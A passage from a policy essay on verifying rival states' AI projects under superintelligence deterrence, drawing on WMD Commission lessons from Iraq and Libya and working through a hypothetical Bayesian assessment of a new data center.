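All this requires states to know what their rivals are doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in a magazine that Hendrycks edits, argues that they may not know enough. The deterrence proposal relies mainly on monitoring compute, chips and data centers, though it also mentions watching what scientists do. In the commentary's example, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is surging ahead, when China is preparing a nationwide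 cloud computing service. Washington sabotages the project, and China retaliates. The opposite mistake is also possible: American spies miss a powerful new model design, and the United States responds too late.

Speed would make both mistakes more likely. A state that suspects a breakthrough can wait for better information or attack at once, and if each side expects the other to attack on suspicion, both have a reason to attack first. The commentary also points out that a state might spread false information to make its AI look less advanced. Khrushchev exaggerated his missile force to frighten his rivals, but a government that fears sabotage would want to look weak, and its denials would be about as unreliable as his boasts.

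Other critics doubt that the threat could work at all. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argues that nuclear deterrence depends on a clear red line, a nuclear attack, and that MAIM does not work the same way. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, calls the proposed red lines unclear and impossible to monitor. It also questions whether sabotage could stop a project for long.

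Hendrycks and Khoja reply that many of these complaints apply to any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. Poor intelligence would tempt frightened states to attack early in any such race. They argue that their proposal would make this less likely, because states would discuss their red lines, agree on steps between a protest and a missile strike, and accept some inspection. They also say that red lines don't have to be exact. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. They say that most projections put the time from a recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave time to act. One critic, David Abecassis, thinks it could take days or weeks.

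They are right that the danger of misreading a rival would exist without their proposal. But a state that has prepared its sabotage and promised to use it is less free to wait when a report is doubtful. The proposal therefore requires better observation than an ordinary rivalry does, and most of the inspections that would provide it don't exist yet. The power grid is also a poor comparison, because everyone would notice a blackout, whereas a recursion is a way of using chips, and satellite images would show the same building before and after it began. Even a spy who found out that most of a developer's chips were being used for research would learn little, because that is already normal.

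### Acting early or waiting

The best argument for acting on early signs is that a test of the finished model may come too late. By the time outsiders can test it, its owner may have been using it for months, possibly to build its successor. A government may also keep its best model secret, so outsiders would test only the second best. Some responses, such as refusing to sell chips, work only in advance.

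Libya's nuclear program shows that early action can succeed even when analysts misjudge the capability. The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005), which also covers Iraq's tubes, treats Libya as largely a success. By 2000 American intelligence had learned that a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan was sending Libya centrifuge technology. Intelligence later helped governments seize centrifuge parts from the *BBC China*, a ship bound for Libya. The commission calls such operations a critical factor in Libya's decision to open its weapons programs to inspectors, and the country gave up the programs in December 2003.

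Analysts used Libya's purchases to judge fairly accurately what equipment it had, but they greatly overestimated what it could do with that equipment. In 1999 they estimated that Libya could have a nuclear weapon in 2015. In 2001, after learning of new purchases, they said it could have one as early as 2007. Inspectors then found that Libya had made too little progress for 2007 to be realistic. The commission concluded that analysts often equated buying parts with being able to make them work.

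Seizing the cargo was still a good decision, because it would have done little damage if the parts had been harmless. Bombing Libya in 2002 to beat the 2007 date would have done great damage because of a mistake about timing.

The case for waiting is strongest while a data center is still under construction, because no model has been trained there yet. Analysts can use the months before it opens, and the time that training then takes, to find out who owns the site and what it is for. The government loses little by waiting if it can still respond later.

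That argument fails for a site already running. Its owner can move the chips from serving customers to research without building anything, so there may be no warning. A government worried about recursion would therefore do better to arrange in advance ways of checking existing sites than to react to each new building.

### Five checks, starting with the cheapest

Before ordering any photographs, an analyst can write down the innocent explanation and what she would expect to see if it were true. A new data center that belongs to a cloud company should have advertised prices, salespeople and customers from several industries, while one that houses a secret government project should have none of these. This exercise takes an hour and needs no technology, but it won't help if nobody thinks of the true explanation. The WMD Commission wanted analysts to do it with every piece of evidence about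 dual-use items, because a formal challenge at the end was not enough. It also wanted official contrarians to argue for less alarming readings as well as more alarming ones.

Every list should include the possibility that the watchers have started looking harder. Between 2001 and 2002, American agencies more than doubled the number of satellite images they collected of suspected Iraqi weapons sites. The analysts didn't know how much coverage had grown, so when they saw more activity at ammunition depots, they thought Iraq was moving chemical weapons. The commission concluded that much of the apparent increase in activity may have come from the additional images. Anyone who tracks data centers can make the same mistake when they extend their search to a new country.

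Next she should look for the easiest fact to check that would distinguish between the explanations. For Iraq's tubes, it was the specification of the Italian rocket. For a data center, it may be whether anyone can rent its chips, which she can check by asking for a price. Job advertisements, customers' announcements and company filings may also help. SpaceX's filing gave the number of chips in Colossus 2, which no photograph of the roof could show. In 2026 such sources are plentiful for commercial sites in open countries but scarce for secret sites. They can also mislead, because an owner may rent out a tenth of the chips and keep the rest.

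The third check is how much power the site uses. Floor area is a poor guide, as the empty Chinese data centers of 2025 showed, and cooling equipment indicates only how much power the site could use. A site built for 500 megawatts (MW) that draws 100 is doing at most about a fifth of the work it could do. The daily pattern of power use can also help distinguish training from serving customers, because a training run keeps thousands of chips busy day and night, while customer demand usually rises and falls.

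But power use can't rule out a recursion. AI systems run models whether they are doing research or serving customers, so the two uses may look much the same on a meter. Meter readings are also hard to get. In 2026, usually only the owner and its electricity supplier knew how much power a site drew from hour to hour. A government can demand the figures for sites at home, but for sites abroad it needs spies or the owner's cooperation.

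If doubts remain, one government can ask the other for an explanation and a visit. A visit settled what the *Yinhe* was carrying, and inspectors matched Iraq's tubes to its rockets before the invasion. In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. As announced, the channel lets the two governments discuss a suspicious site but does not give either a right to enter it.

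Hendrycks and Khoja want states to go further by verifying where chips are and using AI systems to help carry out inspections. AI Frontiers objects that AI-assisted verification doesn't exist yet and may arrive too late. Ordinary visits need no new technology, but the two countries would have to agree to them.

Inspectors in a data center could count the chips, identify them, see how the owner had connected them and talk to the staff. To learn what the chips had done the month before, they would need the owner's records and some way to check them, such as repeating a sample of the recorded work on machines they trust. Owners would worry that inspectors might steal their methods, so the checking machines could stay on the site and report only whether the results matched.

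Visits to Libya confirmed most of what analysts believed about its nuclear equipment, but whether the country had ever wanted biological weapons was still unresolved when the commission reported. The suspected biological weapons sites that inspectors visited all had legitimate civilian uses, and Libyan officials gave conflicting accounts of the country's past intentions. A data center is more like those sites than like centrifuge parts, because nothing about the building shows what it is for.

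The last check is to test the models themselves. Anyone can already test a model whose developer has released it, and the UK AI Security Institute has tested Chinese ones. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models or appoint independent experts to do it, and the Commission's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. The law covers models that companies offer in the EU, so it wouldn't apply to one that a foreign army kept for itself.

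Evaluators who work inside a developer could learn much more. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to having outside evaluators embedded there, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. Depending on their access, they could see unreleased models and learn how a company divides its compute, which satellites can't show. But these are pledges, and both companies are American. Washington would learn nothing from the evaluators about a Chinese project, and Beijing would be reassured only if it trusted them.

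A model that fails a test may do better with other tools, more time or further training, and its owner may have a reason to make it look worse than it is. Failure is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks a capability, while success under good conditions is strong evidence that it has one. An analyst can combine tests with compute estimates to get a range. The test sets a minimum for what the developer can do, and the compute limits how large a training run the site could have supported.

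### Reporting a weak case honestly

Careful checks do little good if the final report obscures their results. The WMD Commission found that the 2002 estimate on Iraq gave readers a much stronger impression than the evidence supported. The commission's criticisms apply just as well to reports about chips.

The phrase "most agencies believe" concealed that the Department of Energy, which understood centrifuges best, was in the minority on the tubes. It also made the agreement about Iraq's nuclear program look more solid than it was, because the CIA wouldn't have reached its conclusion without the tubes. A report on a data center should put any serious dissent next to the main judgment, with the dissenters' reasons and expertise.

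It should also admit early how thin the evidence is. The Iraq estimate acknowledged that the agencies knew even less about the nuclear program than before the 1991 war, but only on page 13, after twice telling readers that Iraq was rebuilding it. Few busy officials read that far, and the summary contained fewer caveats than the text. The document ran to about 90 pages, almost twice the usual length, which suggested plenty of evidence.

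Uncertainty can also get lost when analysts base one judgment on another, which the commission calls layering. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had gradually been coming to think Iraq had little left. Then they received reports on biological weapons that Curveball had made up. They reasoned that a country hiding one kind of weapon was probably hiding the other, and became more confident again that Iraq had chemical weapons.

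Estimates of AI are prone to layering because each step from a site's power to a model's ability uses the previous result. If an analyst passes on only her best guess each time, the last figure looks as solid as the first. She should also pass on the range, and tell her readers when an early figure changes. For example, anyone who had quoted the first estimate for Huawei's data center in Wuhu needed to know that it had been revised.

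Finally, a report should separate what a rival could do from what it is doing. The estimates on Libya gave the year by which it "could" finish a nuclear warhead, but not how likely it was to do so. An official who reads that a country could train a record-breaking model by next summer will want to know whether anyone there is trying. If the analysts don't know, they should say so in the same sentence as the estimate.

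The commission recognized that too many qualifications can make a report useless. It said a conclusion should be as uncertain as the evidence. If analysts deliberately describe the worst case, they can say that too. The CIA did this in a paper on possible links between Iraq and al-Qaeda, telling readers that the paper was an aggressive attempt to connect scattered facts. The Iraq estimate also leaned towards the worst case, but it included no such warning.

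### A new data center in the desert

Suppose satellite images show a large new data center in a remote part of a rival country. Its cooling equipment could support about 500 MW of computing hardware. That would be enough for about 230,000 chips like those at Colossus 2, and a 90-day training run on all of them at 40 percent of peak speed would use about 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. With chips like those at Wuhu, the training run would use less than a quarter as much.

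The analyst fears a secret government project to automate AI research. The innocent explanation is a commercial developer. From what she knows of the country, she puts the chance of a secret project at 10 percent. All the probabilities here are invented.

| Step | What she learns | Chance of this from a secret project | Chance of this from a commercial site | New chance of a secret project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
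| Detection | The site is large and remote | Equal | Equal | 10% |
| A cheap fact | Nobody can rent chips there | 90% | 30% | 25% |
| Power use | The load is high and steady | 60% | 40% | 33% |
| A visit | Chips, staff and records fit a commercial developer | 10% | 50% | 9% |
| A test | The developer releases a model that fits the site's compute | 20% | 80% | 2% |

The discovery doesn't change her estimate, because either kind of owner would want a large site with cheap land and power. Before checking further, she writes down that a commercial site would probably have customers. She finds no publicly known customers, so she raises her estimate of the chance of a secret project to 25 percent.

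She already knows that this site rents out no chips, so she should compare its steady load with the loads of commercial sites that also keep all their chips. A company with such a site may well be training its own model, which would also explain the steady load. Suppose that 40 percent of these sites run a steady load, compared with only 20 percent of all commercial sites. Her estimate then rises only to 33 percent. If she used the 20 percent figure instead, the load would seem three times as likely from a secret project as from a commercial site, and her estimate would jump to 50 percent.

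If her government would sabotage the site at anything above 40 percent, it would attack based on the careless calculation but not the careful one.

Her government asks for a visit instead, and the inspectors find a commercial developer with plausible records. The chance of a secret project drops to 9 percent rather than zero, because a government could prepare a convincing cover. Some months later the developer releases a model, and outside testers find it about as good as the best American ones. A secret project might also release such a model to hide a better one, but an ordinary company is much more likely to release one, so the estimate falls to 2 percent.

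The analyst's initial alarm about the site's purpose was false. But the tests also show that the rival country has a very good model. She should report this separately, as a demonstrated capability, so that officials don't take the false alarm as proof that the country is behind.

Suppose the other government had refused the visit. In this example, half of commercial sites would refuse or fail a visit, compared with 90 percent of secret projects. A refusal would raise the chance of a secret project from 33 to 47 percent. That is above the threshold for sabotage, even though the site is still more likely to be innocent than not.

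If the two countries had agreed on regular visits years earlier, and 95 percent of commercial sites passed them, a refusal would raise the chance of a secret project to 90 percent, and a successful visit would lower it to 5 percent. The analyst would learn much more from the same inspection because innocent owners would be used to letting inspectors in.
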